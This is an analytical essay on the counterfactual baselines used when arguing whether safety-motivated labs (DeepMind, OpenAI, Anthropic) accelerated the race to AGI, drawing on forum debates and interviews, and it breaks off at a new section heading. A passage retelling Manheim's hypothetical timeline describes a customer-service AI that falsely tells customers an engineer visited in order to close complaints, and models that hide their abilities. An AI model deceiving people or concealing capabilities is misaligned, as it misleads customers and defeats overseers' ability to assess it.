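# The counterfactual baseline in arguments that safety-motivated labs accelerated the race to AGI

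## Why a claim of acceleration needs a baseline

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do, as DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg described it to Patel in the podcast interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. Several companies now pursue AGI openly. The safety-motivated labs in this report are DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders say they started them partly because they thought AGI's arrival could go badly.

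Critics argue that the three safety-motivated labs made things worse by joining the effort to build AGI, because they brought AGI closer and started a race. In a race, several developers each try to build it first and treat the others' progress as a reason to spend more, release sooner or test less. The usual reply is that AGI was coming anyway. Both sides are comparing what happened with what would have happened without these labs, but they often don't describe that alternative.

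### The three labs

Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. According to TIME, its mission was to solve intelligence by developing AGI and then use it on humanity's problems, which is not obviously a safety mission. The safety motive comes mostly from Legg. He told Patel that he had worried about AGI safety since well before DeepMind and that the company always had a group working on it, though he also said it made its first safety hire in about 2013. That person would agree only to work part-time because he feared that dropping his other research would hurt his career. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI group, in April 2023.

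OpenAI began as a non-profit on 11 December 2015, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and a pledge of $1 billion from its backers. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to advance AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", and warned that human-level AI could do great damage if people built or used it incorrectly. It wanted there to be a leading research institution, when human-level AI arrived, that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the text that day for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. In that copy, AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The sentence on OpenAI's site now ends at "as possible", without the word "safely", which was the announcement's only mention of safety by name.

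Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, its vice-president of safety and policy, left with at least nine colleagues to start Anthropic (AI Business, *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*). Anthropic's announcement of a later funding round dates the company's founding to the beginning of 2021. It made its public debut that May, with a plan to make large AI models more reliable, easier to interpret and more responsive to human feedback (Anthropic, 2021). Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the founders' reasons at more length. They thought AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and "we aren't confident it will go well".

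### Effect as a difference

To say that a lab changed something is to make a claim about an effect, and an effect is a difference between two outcomes:

effect = outcome in the actual world − outcome in the baseline

The baseline is an imagined world, with some past fact changed, that we compare with the actual one. A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened in that world. Acceleration here means only that some AI capability arrived earlier than it would have in the stated baseline.

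The size of an estimated acceleration depends on when the capability would otherwise have arrived. Suppose a capability arrived in mid-2023. One person thinks it would have arrived in mid-2026 without a given lab, so they estimate an acceleration of three years. Another thinks a competitor would have reached it by the end of 2023, so they estimate six months. Their estimates differ by a factor of six, even if they agree on everything that actually happened.

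Nobody can observe when a milestone would have been reached without the safety-motivated labs. For AGI, the actual date is also uncertain because people disagree about what would count as its arrival, so the argument tends to rely on milestones with known dates, such as OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020.

Patel asked Legg where AI progress would have been without DeepMind, which is more of a baseline than most people offer. Legg replied, "I think we have accelerated capabilities", but added that the counterfactuals are difficult. DeepMind did not make ImageNet, the image collection that drew much early investment into the field, but it did make AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players and changed some people's minds. He guessed that DeepMind may have sped things up a bit, but that much of it "would have happened before too long anyway", because researchers keep finding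 that someone else is about to publish the same idea. His admission deserves some weight because it goes against his interest. The reassurance that follows doesn't, and it assumes that everybody else would have carried on as before without DeepMind, which is a large part of what the critics dispute.

In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post as *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that his group left OpenAI because it felt the company's leaders were not taking safety seriously, and he called the four years since "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of doing things. The comparison may well be informative about how the two companies behave. But it can't show whether Anthropic accelerated the race, because that requires a comparison with a history in which Anthropic is absent, and these two companies share one history, competing for the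 same customers and staff.

Critics can also leave out the baseline. A reader commenting on the *Anthropic* post that carried the *Core views* text on the Effective Altruism Forum worried that a step the company was taking would only have the effect of "increasing arms race dynamics", but didn't say compared with what. The answer would differ depending on whether the comparison was with a world with no Anthropic, one where its founders stayed at OpenAI, or one where Anthropic did its research but sold nothing.

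### The question of August 2020

The fullest early discussion of this problem took place on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. A few months after GPT-3 appeared, a user called adamShimi asked there whether OpenAI was increasing existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Friends had been asking him this, usually after discussing GPT-3 and how much OpenAI invested in making models more capable. He later reworded the question to assume OpenAI had good intentions and ask only about consequences. Ben Hoffman had already made the charge in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, whose title makes a comparison without stating the baseline.

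Vaniver, a forum member who had previously worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied that "increasing" requires some baseline, and that it is not obvious which one to pick. Vaniver shrewdly used MIRI as the example instead of OpenAI, because MIRI is a small non-profit that exists to reduce the risk from AI, and readers of the forum would mostly have agreed on whether it raised or lowered that risk. Even so, the question "is MIRI decreasing the risk?" contains several different questions.

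One possible baseline is a world without any of the people employed at MIRI. This baseline counts all their work as MIRI's effect, including what they would have done in other jobs, so it will usually give the largest estimate of that effect.

If the organisation instead collapses and its staff find work elsewhere, the comparison isolates what the institution adds to its people through a shared office, funding and an agenda. That contribution could be large, or it could be negative if some of them would do better work in other jobs.

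Alternatively, another body could absorb MIRI. The people, and perhaps the programme, would stay together, but MIRI would lose its independence. Measured against this baseline, MIRI's effect is that of having a separate organisation with its own leadership.

In Vaniver's next, odder variant, MIRI keeps its name and staff but has a null mission, so it pays salaries and produces nothing. For a safety group, this looks close to the case where the group vanishes. For a lab that builds powerful models, it would be a strange baseline, because hundreds of able engineers would be doing nothing and no competitor could hire them. Whether the comparison makes the lab look good or bad would depend on the reader's view of its models.

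Finally, there is the margin, where MIRI has slightly more or less money. Vaniver pointed out that gaining and losing money need not have equal and opposite effects. Let R(m) be the risk when MIRI has m dollars. R(m − d) might be higher than R(m), because firing any current employee would hurt, while R(m + d) equals R(m), because nobody left is worth hiring. A donor asking what the next dollar does and a historian asking what all the dollars did would then correctly reach opposite conclusions about whether MIRI matters.

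adamShimi accepted the point and chose a baseline, a world where OpenAI does not exist but the people working there still do. This is the analogue of MIRI's collapse. It did not settle the matter, as he saw himself. Some people think it dangerous to push the scaling hypothesis (the idea that making the same kind of network larger, on more data, will keep making it more capable) and expect that OpenAI's safety researchers would have found money elsewhere. For them his imagined world is an improvement. Others expect that someone less careful would have pushed the same hypothesis, and that the home OpenAI gave its safety team was unusual and hard to replace. For them it is worse. So two people can share a baseline and still disagree, though by then they have a definite thing to disagree about, namely what the OpenAI researchers and their competitors would have done from then on.

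While adamShimi looked at the past, David Manheim, another participant, looked at what OpenAI could do next and wanted the alternatives spelled out further. He argued that asking whether OpenAI increases risk is of little use until one says what it might do instead. It could hire safety researchers in place of capabilities researchers, but the capabilities researchers it turned away would work elsewhere, perhaps with more resources, and the safety researchers it hired would have done much the same work anyway for slightly less money. It could hire both, which would dilute its culture and help it compete in a race but also make it more likely to join one. It could move its existing capabilities staff to safety, but it would then struggle to recruit the best capabilities researchers. If growth needed outside money, one would also have to ask what that money would otherwise have funded. Manheim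 also doubted that a single scale of more or less risk could capture much of what matters.

Vaniver thought much of the public argument over whether OpenAI was increasing the risk was about how people should treat the company. People outside OpenAI control their own attitude to it far more than they control the company, so the first question easily becomes a polite way of asking the second.

### What a baseline has to state

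The exchange provides most of the requirements for a usable baseline. One is to specify what is removed. "Without OpenAI" could mean without the company, its researchers, its money or its mission, and the MIRI cases show how much these differ.

A baseline has to give a divergence date, when the imagined world departs from the actual one. Removing Anthropic at the start of 2021 leaves GPT-3 in place, because members of the Anthropic team had already worked on it at OpenAI, as Anthropic noted at its launch. Removing the same people in 2015 puts GPT-3 in doubt. Removing DeepMind in 2010 puts even more in doubt, including everything that other people later did in response to it.

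A lab's estimated effect also depends on what the baseline holds fixed. Vaniver offered a hypothetical in which OpenAI exists because of DeepMind and goes on to build beneficial AI where DeepMind would have failed. DeepMind's direct effect on risk is then bad, but its total effect is good. A baseline that removes DeepMind but keeps OpenAI captures only the direct effect, while one that removes both captures the total effect. The 2015 emails in which OpenAI's founders discussed Google give some support to the idea that OpenAI exists because of DeepMind. The same choice comes up for chip supply, investment and the ideas that Legg thought were already circulating, and holding all of them fixed makes almost any single lab look unimportant.

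The last item is the outcome. People who say the labs "accelerated the race" may mean a change in the arrival date of AGI, the number of serious competitors, the money spent, the amount of safety work or the overall risk of disaster. These can move in different directions, and only a change in the arrival date is acceleration in the sense used here.

A lab can bring AGI forward and still lower the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that with a certain lab, AGI arrives in 2030 with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that in the baseline it arrives in 2033 with a 15 per cent chance, because nobody trained a generation of safety researchers. The lab accelerated AGI by three years and lowered the risk by five percentage points. A lab could also delay AGI and raise the risk. If it persuaded its competitors to hold off until 2035, chips might accumulate in the meantime and make the eventual jump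 in ability so sudden that the chance of catastrophe was 20 per cent, which is higher than in the baseline even though AGI arrived two years later. Someone could still defend the view that earlier AGI is always more dangerous, but they would need an argument about safety work and sudden jumps as well as dates.

Four baselines recur in the debate, usually unstated. In the first, there are no safety-motivated labs, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are never founded. In the second, the same labs or researchers exist, but the founders do not share the worry about safety. Here the ways a lab shapes the people it hires, which Vaniver also discussed, matter most. In the third, Google leads with no OpenAI or Anthropic to challenge it. In the fourth, universities lead a slower field with smaller budgets, and no company focuses on building AGI.

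## Baseline one: no safety-motivated labs

In this baseline nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Most people who use it also remove the worry about AGI that led some of the founders to start the companies. This is sensible, because if the worry produced the companies, anyone who keeps it in the baseline has to explain why nobody acted on it. But removing both changes the question from how three companies affected the race to how a set of ideas and the people who spread them affected it, and the answers can differ a lot.

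### The charge that the worry started the race

Much of the worry goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who co-founded MIRI in 2000, under another name, and later founded LessWrong. The people who gathered around his writing call themselves rationalists. Their community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023). Yudkowsky did not want this credit, but Altman said that he had got Altman and many others interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding when the subject was far outside respectable opinion, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

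Altman took part in the decision to start OpenAI, so he is a first-hand witness on that point. He wasn't one of DeepMind's founders or backers, and "more than anyone else" is hard to take literally when other people designed and trained the models. He also had a motive to provoke Yudkowsky, who two months earlier had more or less blamed Altman and his peers for the coming end of humanity. The newsletter's writer took the post as retaliation. Still, the claim about OpenAI is specific enough to count as some evidence.

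There is better evidence about DeepMind. Yudkowsky, the investor Peter Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil started an annual conference on AI in 2006, and according to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, Hassabis met Thiel there and secured his backing. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), drawing on the New York Times, reports that Hassabis went to a party at Thiel's house and talked to him about chess, explaining that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, which have the same nominal value. Thiel then made the first major investment in DeepMind. Since Hassabis did the persuading himself, Yudkowsky's help in creating the conference was essential only if Hassabis would not have found another route to Thiel, or another investor with similar tastes, within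 a year or two.

Salon (2024) made the same charge against Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer and prominent funder of AI safety. Tallinn signed the 2023 open letter that described the labs as "locked in an out-of-control race", yet he had invested early in DeepMind and later met regularly with people at OpenAI. Salon concluded that he played a crucial role in starting and feeding the race. Tallinn has since written on LessWrong that he took no part in DeepMind's first round, and that his fund invested in the second and third and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. "Crucial" therefore looks too strong, since DeepMind had already raised money without him. But his account doesn't answer the complaint that he funded something he thought dangerous.

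For OpenAI, the evidence beyond Altman's word is thin. One forum participant readily accepted the charge for Anthropic but wanted more evidence for OpenAI, arguing that key people talking at effective altruist conferences falls far short of showing that OpenAI would not exist without effective altruism. Others find the charge plausible for both DeepMind and OpenAI. Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety that made a grant to OpenAI in 2017, passed on the scientist Michael Nielsen's view that causing the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI was one of the largest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI. Berger did not say that Nielsen was right, or that the effect was clearly bad.

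### Five years, or ten to forty

The numbers people attach to this charge come mostly from a single discussion in 2023. Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, had been providing offices in Berkeley for people working on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend). *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) explains why they were closing and includes some internal messages. The writer of one message thought that alignment ideas and the communities around them had played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of all three labs, and would feel better about a world where none of the three existed. They were quite uncertain about this, but thought the effect on when AGI would arrive was quite large.

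A commenter asked whether "quite large" meant 6 to 48 months or more than a decade. Someone replied that a decade was extreme and gave about a 3 per cent chance that people close to the rationalist community had brought AGI forward by more than ten years. Another participant, who was very angry about what had happened, put the speed-up at around five years "in expectation", meaning the probability-weighted average. Someone else was surprised the figure was so low and had thought people meant 10 to 40 years.

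These are all guesses. Nobody showed a calculation, and the range of 10 to 40 years was one person's impression of what others believed, which nobody in the exchange defended. The same person went on to say that giving up the whole history of LessWrong, including its account of the alignment problem, would not obviously be worth five years of delay. They thought that without that history, people would have put about a hundred times less direct effort into the problem. Whether or not the factor of a hundred is right, this is the right kind of comparison, because it weighs the years lost against the safety work gained.

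Someone in the thread argued that the falling price of computing puts a ceiling on the estimate. Unless hardware progress stops, today's experiments will become cheap enough that somebody will eventually try them on a modest budget. Suppose a training run costs $100 million and the price of computation halves every two years. After ten years and five halvings, the same run costs about $3 million, which a large company can spend on a speculative experiment. On this reasoning, no group of enthusiasts could have brought AGI forward by much more than a decade, because other people would have run the same experiment once hardware was cheap enough.

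The commenter who had asked about 6 to 48 months distinguished when serious work on AGI starts from when it finishes. On this view, the safety-minded founders might have started the work ten years early by making it respectable to spend millions on training general models. Without them, demand from video games would still have funded better graphics chips, and hobbyists would have noticed what the chips could do. The late starters would then make the easy gains quickly and reach AGI less than 48 months after us. The commenter allowed an exception if progress depended on a long sequence of ideas, each needing the one before, but thought recent progress looked more like people trying things once the hardware permitted.

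### Manheim's quiet timeline

David Manheim, who had asked people to spell out alternatives in the 2020 discussion of OpenAI, later wrote one. In *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* (2025), he imagines a world where Yudkowsky never talked to Hassabis, Altman or Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to bring AI risk to academic attention. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, AI scientists who in reality warn about the technology, never worry about it. Nobody takes AGI seriously outside science fiction, and nobody founds the three labs.

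His world before 2020 still has AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that showed how well large neural networks could work on graphics chips. But companies buy the chips and refit their data centres years later than they did in our world. Google Brain, Microsoft and a handful of Chinese labs do most of the research. Engineers use reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding its successes) to route traffic and auction advertisements, and nobody uses it to win a televised Go match. Google's researchers still invent the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, because they need it for machine translation. They adopt it because it runs well on many chips at once, and no one talks about making it ever larger.

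In this baseline, cloud vendors release the first very large language models in 2021 with little publicity. The models are between GPT-2 and GPT-3 in ability. Vendors sell access by the word and leave customers to deal with offensive output. They have little interest in training on human preferences, the method that made chatbots polite and helpful in our world, because it is expensive and nobody is pressing for it.

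By 2023 people use the models far more, but the models have barely grown. Big firms sell them to other businesses for customer service and sales. Researchers at the same firms publish small models that anyone may use, and hobbyists build on them. Some hobbyists train much larger models on stolen data and see real improvement, but they can't afford to continue. Over the next few years the big firms quietly start training larger models too.

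Scaling takes off only around 2025, when the largest training runs use about as much computation as OpenAI used for GPT-3.5. Companies have also begun connecting models to email, web forms and databases, and some of these systems cause problems. For example, a telecom company's customer-service agent, rewarded for closing complaints quickly, starts telling customers that an engineer has already visited and found no fault. The company apologises and adds a dashboard, but nobody calls for a pause.

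In 2026 regulators respond to individual accidents, requiring human review in one industry and traceable sources in another. Training a model as large as GPT-4 now costs several million dollars, compared with the hundred million or more that OpenAI spent. A few labs start studying how to keep models pursuing their intended objectives, because misbehaviour costs them money.

Firms spend billions in 2027, on 2027 hardware. They build models at the level of GPT-6 (a rough scale, since GPT-6 did not exist when Manheim wrote) and immediately use them internally. Outsiders believe that progress has stalled, since the public benchmarks are saturated and product demonstrations all look alike. The models are badly misaligned and hide some of their abilities, but no one is looking for this. By 2028 this world has mostly caught up with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario for the arrival of superhuman AI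 in our own world. People finally see safety as urgent, but probably too late, because the models already run much of logistics and finance.

Manheim concludes that the labs did accelerate progress, but that removing them would not have gained time for safety. Without MIRI, he writes, someone would still eventually have noticed that scaling works, and by default the later discovery would have led to faster progress afterwards, with far less attention to safety. The extra years would have been of little use if nobody knew there was a problem to work on.

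Manheim also says that "none of this is evidence" and that he is wary of reasoning from fiction. The scenario still shows how a lab's estimated acceleration depends on the milestone. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and models of that size appear in Manheim's world in 2026, so in this story the labs brought them forward by about three years. By 2028 the gap has shrunk to perhaps a year. Both critics and defenders of the labs can therefore find support in the scenario, depending on which milestone they choose.

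But the quick finish depends on a second divergence from our history. In Manheim's scenario, the cost of a GPT-4-sized model falls from at least $100 million to several million within three years. If "several" means five, the cost falls twentyfold, halving roughly every eight months. That is far faster than the two-year doubling associated with Moore's law, in a world that has spent less on AI chips and AI research than ours. Manheim accounts for part of the fall by having ASML, the Dutch company with a monopoly on the most advanced chip-making machines, license its technology to Intel, Nvidia, TSMC and other firms during the pandemic. This change has nothing to do with whether anyone worried about AGI. Without it, chips would stay scarce for longer, and the slow start might lead to a slow finish. An overhang, in which hardware and ideas allow more capability than anyone has yet built, can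 still form, but its size depends on how many chips people make for other reasons.

### How different would the world have been?

One commenter on Manheim's story thought that a world without Yudkowsky, Bostrom "or any direct replacement" would look much more like ours than Manheim's did. Other people and organisations would be in the lead, progress would be perhaps 6 to 12 months behind by 2025, and there would be less work on alignment. The commenter thought this because the idea of thinking machines was already widespread. Introductory philosophy courses covered it, most people in technology knew of the Turing test, and IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had been a major cultural event. Science fiction was full of robot takeovers, and Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec were publishing dates for when computers would match people. Yudkowsky did connect founders with funders, but on this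 account he sped up something that many people were already attempting.

Manheim replied that people who argue like this don't take counterfactuals seriously, because they assume that technology arrives on a fixed schedule. He asked whether language models would have been the focus if Microsoft and Facebook had led AI with the goals they had. He pointed out that solar power stalled for a couple of decades after people lost interest in the 1970s and 1980s, and that nuclear power stalled too. He also argued that founders matter, since companies that began with a concern for safety behave very differently from those that did not.

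The solar example is a good reply to the commenter, but it creates a problem for Manheim. If a promising technology can sit idle for twenty years, then scaling in a world without the labs might have waited until the 2040s. In that case the labs accelerated AGI enormously, as the critics say. His argument works only if scaling is neglected just long enough for the worry to be missing. He could fairly reply that chips, unlike solar panels, kept improving for other reasons, but that is also the commenter's argument for a small delay.

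Some evidence counts against the commenter's claim that everyone already had the idea. "It's impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014", Altman said in a Bloomberg interview quoted by Fortune (2025), adding that people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI effort. Altman benefits from a story in which he was early and brave, and at least one very rich company was not afraid, since Google bought DeepMind that same year. Both accounts can still be true, because a great many people had the idea of a thinking machine but hardly anyone was prepared to risk a career or a fund on building one soon. Concern about AGI seems to have changed the number of people who took it seriously as a project, which matters more for the founding of companies than for what philosophy students read.

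Another commenter suspected that Manheim's world could end up resembling ours. Replika, a company that makes chatbot companions, might have developed large language models on its own, then scaled them up because users wanted companions clever enough to write an essay or check a child's homework. When chatbots drove some users to suicide, governments might have begun asking how to give the models human values. Manheim pointed out that Replika's early software scaled badly and that the company soon replaced it with a system based on OpenAI's GPT-2, which does not exist in his world. The commenter conceded that the route was unlikely, given how little anyone had done about Meta's misbehaving chatbots. That concession is fair for the step about values, but I would guess the commenter was right about scaling, since companies commonly respond to demand for a cleverer product.

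### Would company heads have warned the public?

Concern about AGI also changed what the people running AI companies say in public. In a separate forum thread, one participant argued that humanity is clearly more likely to stop AI development altogether in our world than in one where Hassabis, Amodei or Altman had stayed out of the field. The head of a leading AI company would not, by default, say that AI might kill everyone. Most AI researchers did not take the risk seriously when these three entered the field, so without them the public would be hearing reassurance from people at Nvidia, Google Brain and Meta.

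Another participant replied that leading scientists already knew the arguments about the risk, but began to take it seriously when they saw systems that impressed them. OpenAI provided that demonstration. On this view, if OpenAI had not pushed ahead, the same scientists would have become alarmed later, at the same level of capability, and the public could have sided with them against the companies.

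This reply works for a world without the companies if the arguments for concern still exist. It doesn't work for Manheim's world, where nobody wrote the warnings for Hinton and Russell to recall, and the two never worry. In that world, impressive systems arrive and people treat each failure as a fault to patch. The first participant's case also has a gap. A warning from a company head lowers the risk only if somebody acts on it, and investors also learn from it how powerful the product might become.

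### Removing the concern, the money and the companies separately

Manheim's counterfactual world lacks the concern about AGI, the early money and introductions that came with that concern, and the companies themselves. A counterfactual could remove any one of these and keep the other two, to the extent that they were separate historically.

Suppose that only the concern about AI safety is removed, so Thiel is still rich and Hassabis still wants to build AGI. One participant in the Lightcone thread listed people who would have worked on AI without LessWrong, including Hassabis, Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, later OpenAI's chief scientist. DeepMind would probably still exist in some form, though it might struggle to find its first investor. It is doubtful that OpenAI would exist, if Altman is right about Yudkowsky's part in it, and Anthropic almost certainly would not. The estimate of 6 to 12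 months fits this case best, because the commenter who gave it imagined a world without the thinkers, in which other organisations took the labs' place.

Concern about AI safety may also have sped up AI development through research. Safety researchers helped develop training on human preferences, and one forum participant guesses that this work removed an obstacle to selling language models and caused a huge rise in investment. Manheim's story partly supports this guess, since models in it stay blunt and hard to use without such training. Even so, if the absence of safety concern would have delayed progress by only a year or so, that delay doesn't seem worth losing most of the alignment work. In that case the concern seems to have been good on balance, and only a much longer delay would change that judgment.

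Removing only the money matters most around 2010, when few investors would consider AGI and a modest investment could decide whether a company survived. Without Thiel's money, DeepMind might have started later or stayed small, and OpenAI's founders would have had less of a rival to react to. The case is much weaker by the end of 2015, because OpenAI launched with a pledge of $1 billion and did not depend on small donors who feared AGI. The charge against the early funders is therefore strong only for DeepMind in its early years, and delaying DeepMind would have delayed AGI only if nobody else had filled the gap.

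The labs look worst under a baseline that removes only the companies. Yudkowsky and Bostrom still write, scientists still know the arguments, and the money that went to the labs might go to alignment research. People then have extra years before AGI and a reason to use them. This is close to the world preferred in the Lightcone message. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj makes a related argument using the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb only once it seemed that Germany was building one. With language models, henryaj argues, it isn't obvious that anyone else was spending millions on training runs or wanted to, so the people who feared AGI may have started the race they meant to win.

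How long the delay would last depends on how much culture drove the race. One forum participant estimated that the race towards autonomous AI agents was closer to 50 per cent cultural than 5 per cent. Another thought culture mattered much less, because large increases in computing power had kept beating cleverer designs and any competent company would have discovered this.

The companies-only world is also the hardest to keep stable. It contains people who believe that AGI is coming, that it could be catastrophic, and that whoever builds it will shape what happens next. Some of these people have wealthy friends who could fund them. Unless something stops them, such as a law, a shared norm against building AGI or a failure to raise money, a few will try to build it themselves because they think that would be safer.

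## Baseline two: the same labs or researchers, with different founders

In this baseline, "safer" means safer than if somebody else built AGI. The comparison is with a world that still has advanced AI research, done by mostly the same people, but where the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not start those companies. Two different worlds fit that description, and it is easy to slide from one to the other mid-argument.

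In the missing-organisation version of this baseline, which adamShimi chose for OpenAI in 2020, the researchers exist but the organisation doesn't, so they take jobs elsewhere. In the other-founders version, a company much like OpenAI or Anthropic exists, with similar staff and money, but its leaders don't think AGI is dangerous. The first measures the effect of the organisation beyond what its researchers would have done elsewhere, and the second measures the effect of the founders' worry about AGI.

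### What an employer adds to its staff

Vaniver, who had pressed adamShimi for a baseline, thought that OpenAI's main effects came through the people it hired and the influence it failed to have on everyone else. There are three ways an employer can change what its staff do.

Vaniver illustrated the role of resources with two imagined researchers, Dr. Light and Dr. Wily, named after Mega Man characters. Light's research is beneficial, so giving him more money makes things go better. Wily's is harmful, so giving him more money makes things go worse. But Wily would keep working if a lab turned him away, so the effect of hiring him depends on the resources he would have elsewhere. Suppose he would have 100 units of computing at OpenAI and 80 at his next-best employer. Then OpenAI is responsible for the harm he does with the extra 20. If the next-best employer would give him 120, OpenAI is holding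 him back by hiring him.

An employer also influences what researchers work on and when they release it. Some people have a good idea for improving machine learning and don't much mind what they apply it to, so a manager could assign them to cancer detection or missile guidance. Others would publish their models by default but wouldn't object if management delayed a release.

Finally, staff pick up opinions from colleagues, which Vaniver called osmosis. Many researchers think mostly about technical problems and get their political views socially, so whether they believe that the benefits of AI should be spread widely or kept in a few hands might depend on whom they work with.

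adamShimi thought osmosis was the most clearly positive of these for OpenAI, provided that its ordinary engineers heard about safety at all, which he didn't know. He also pointed out an effect on people OpenAI never hired. GPT-3 was impressive enough that a student might see it and go into capabilities research without giving safety much thought. The missing-organisation version has to include people like that student, although it is tempting to track only the staff.

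Resources are the most likely of the three to change when AGI arrives, because training large models takes a lot of money concentrated in one place. Opinions matter more for what people do when their employer wants to go faster. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately. Reece (2026) noted that the signatories worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other labs. They may have absorbed their concern at work. Or the labs may have hired people who were already worried, in which case the same people would be just as worried elsewhere, but with less access to the models.

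### Why defenders prefer other founders

Under the other-founders version, a lab hardly accelerates anything, and this follows from how the baseline is set up. Let p be the probability that a similar lab would have appeared without these founders. Let d be the delay to AGI if it did appear, perhaps because it started later or had weaker staff, and let D be the delay if it did not. Then

expected acceleration = p × d + (1 − p) × D

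Suppose D is three years and d is three months. If p is 0.9, the founders brought AGI forward by about six months in expectation. If p is 0.5, they brought it forward by more than a year and a half. The other-founders version sets p to 1 and d to 0, so the acceleration is zero by assumption. It then compares only the conduct of founders who fear a catastrophe with that of founders who don't, which will usually favor the lab. The estimated acceleration can even be negative, since a careless company might have skipped safety testing and released its models sooner.

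Holden Karnofsky, who ran the funder Open Philanthropy, reasoned this way when Patel asked him about OpenAI. He accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but he thought OpenAI was probably much more interested in the risks than the company he guessed would otherwise be doing similar things. His guess is reasonable, but it contains all three assumptions the defence needs: that a similar lab would have been founded, at a similar time, with similar talent.

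The assumption about founding is easier to accept for Anthropic than for OpenAI. By 2021 anyone could read about GPT-3 and decide to compete with it. If Altman's recollection is right, hardly any investors in 2015 would consider a company that aimed at AGI, so p should be lower for OpenAI.

The evidence on timing is mixed. In Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei recalled that his group at OpenAI measured how models improved with scale when a training run cost $1,000 or $10,000, within the budget of an academic grant. Others could therefore have made the same finding cheaply. But he also thought that his group was among the first to recognise it, and that many people inside and outside OpenAI did not accept it. If a rival lab had needed three more years to be convinced, it would not have been a similar lab at a similar time.

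Talent is the most awkward assumption for defenders, because they also say that a safety mission attracts good people. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the newsletter writer Zvi, quotes Amodei as writing that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. If that is true, a company without the mission would have lost some of those recruits, and its models would probably have been worse or later. One participant in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion estimated that people with effective altruist motives had sped up AGI by six months to three years by working at OpenAI, but acknowledged that most people they talked to thought the effect was smaller. Another was surprised that hiring these people rather than others could matter so much. Defenders could reply that high salaries would have drawn a different and equally able group. If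 so, the mission can't have been much of an advantage in recruiting.

### Three ways Anthropic might not have happened

Anthropic is a good case to examine because its founders left jobs at another lab at a definite time, the end of 2020.

If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, it would have kept the people who led the work on GPT-3, so its next models might well have come sooner. But it would have had one fewer rival for customers, investors and staff. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, said he did not want to contribute to what he saw as a race between Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. That race would not exist in this variant. It is harder to guess whether OpenAI would have been more careful. If Amodei is right that its leaders did not take safety seriously even with him as a vice-president,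 staying might have achieved little. But he was explaining why he left, and a larger group of worried senior staff could have mattered in later disputes over how OpenAI was run.

If the founders had dispersed instead, OpenAI would have lost them, as it did in reality, but no new competitor would have gained them. Amodei had come from Google Brain and could have gone back. Others might have gone to universities or non-profits. I think Anthropic's acceleration looks largest against this variant, because the team's skill in training large models would have been split among several employers. Some safety work would probably have suffered too. Amodei said Anthropic paid for a team working on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, for about four years when the work had no commercial value. Few other employers would have done that, although Chris Olah, who led the team, would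 presumably have continued the research in some form.

In the remaining version, other founders start a company that takes Anthropic's place. In a forum discussion of whether this would have happened, one participant asked what would stop a newcomer from hiring people away from the top labs. Another replied that alternatives already existed in Inflection, which Mustafa Suleyman co-founded after leaving DeepMind, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but that both arguably only got going because Anthropic's split from OpenAI had made the race extremely intense. The first participant thought it more likely that they would have started anyway once ChatGPT came out. The other still doubted that they would have attracted huge investment so quickly.

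The two disagreed partly because they were imagining different worlds. The one who expected xAI and Inflection to start anyway imagined that Anthropic had turned down its partnership with Amazon, while the other imagined that Anthropic had never existed. The dates also settle a little of the disagreement. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and xAI started in 2023, so ChatGPT could have prompted it. Inflection started earlier in 2022, before ChatGPT, so it needs a different explanation. Anthropic was about a year old by then, so its example may have mattered, but nobody in the exchange gave evidence that it did.

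Neither company is a good example of what other founders would have done, because Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind and Musk had co-chaired OpenAI. Without the safety-motivated labs, it isn't clear that either man would have started an AI company.

### Anthropic's own reason

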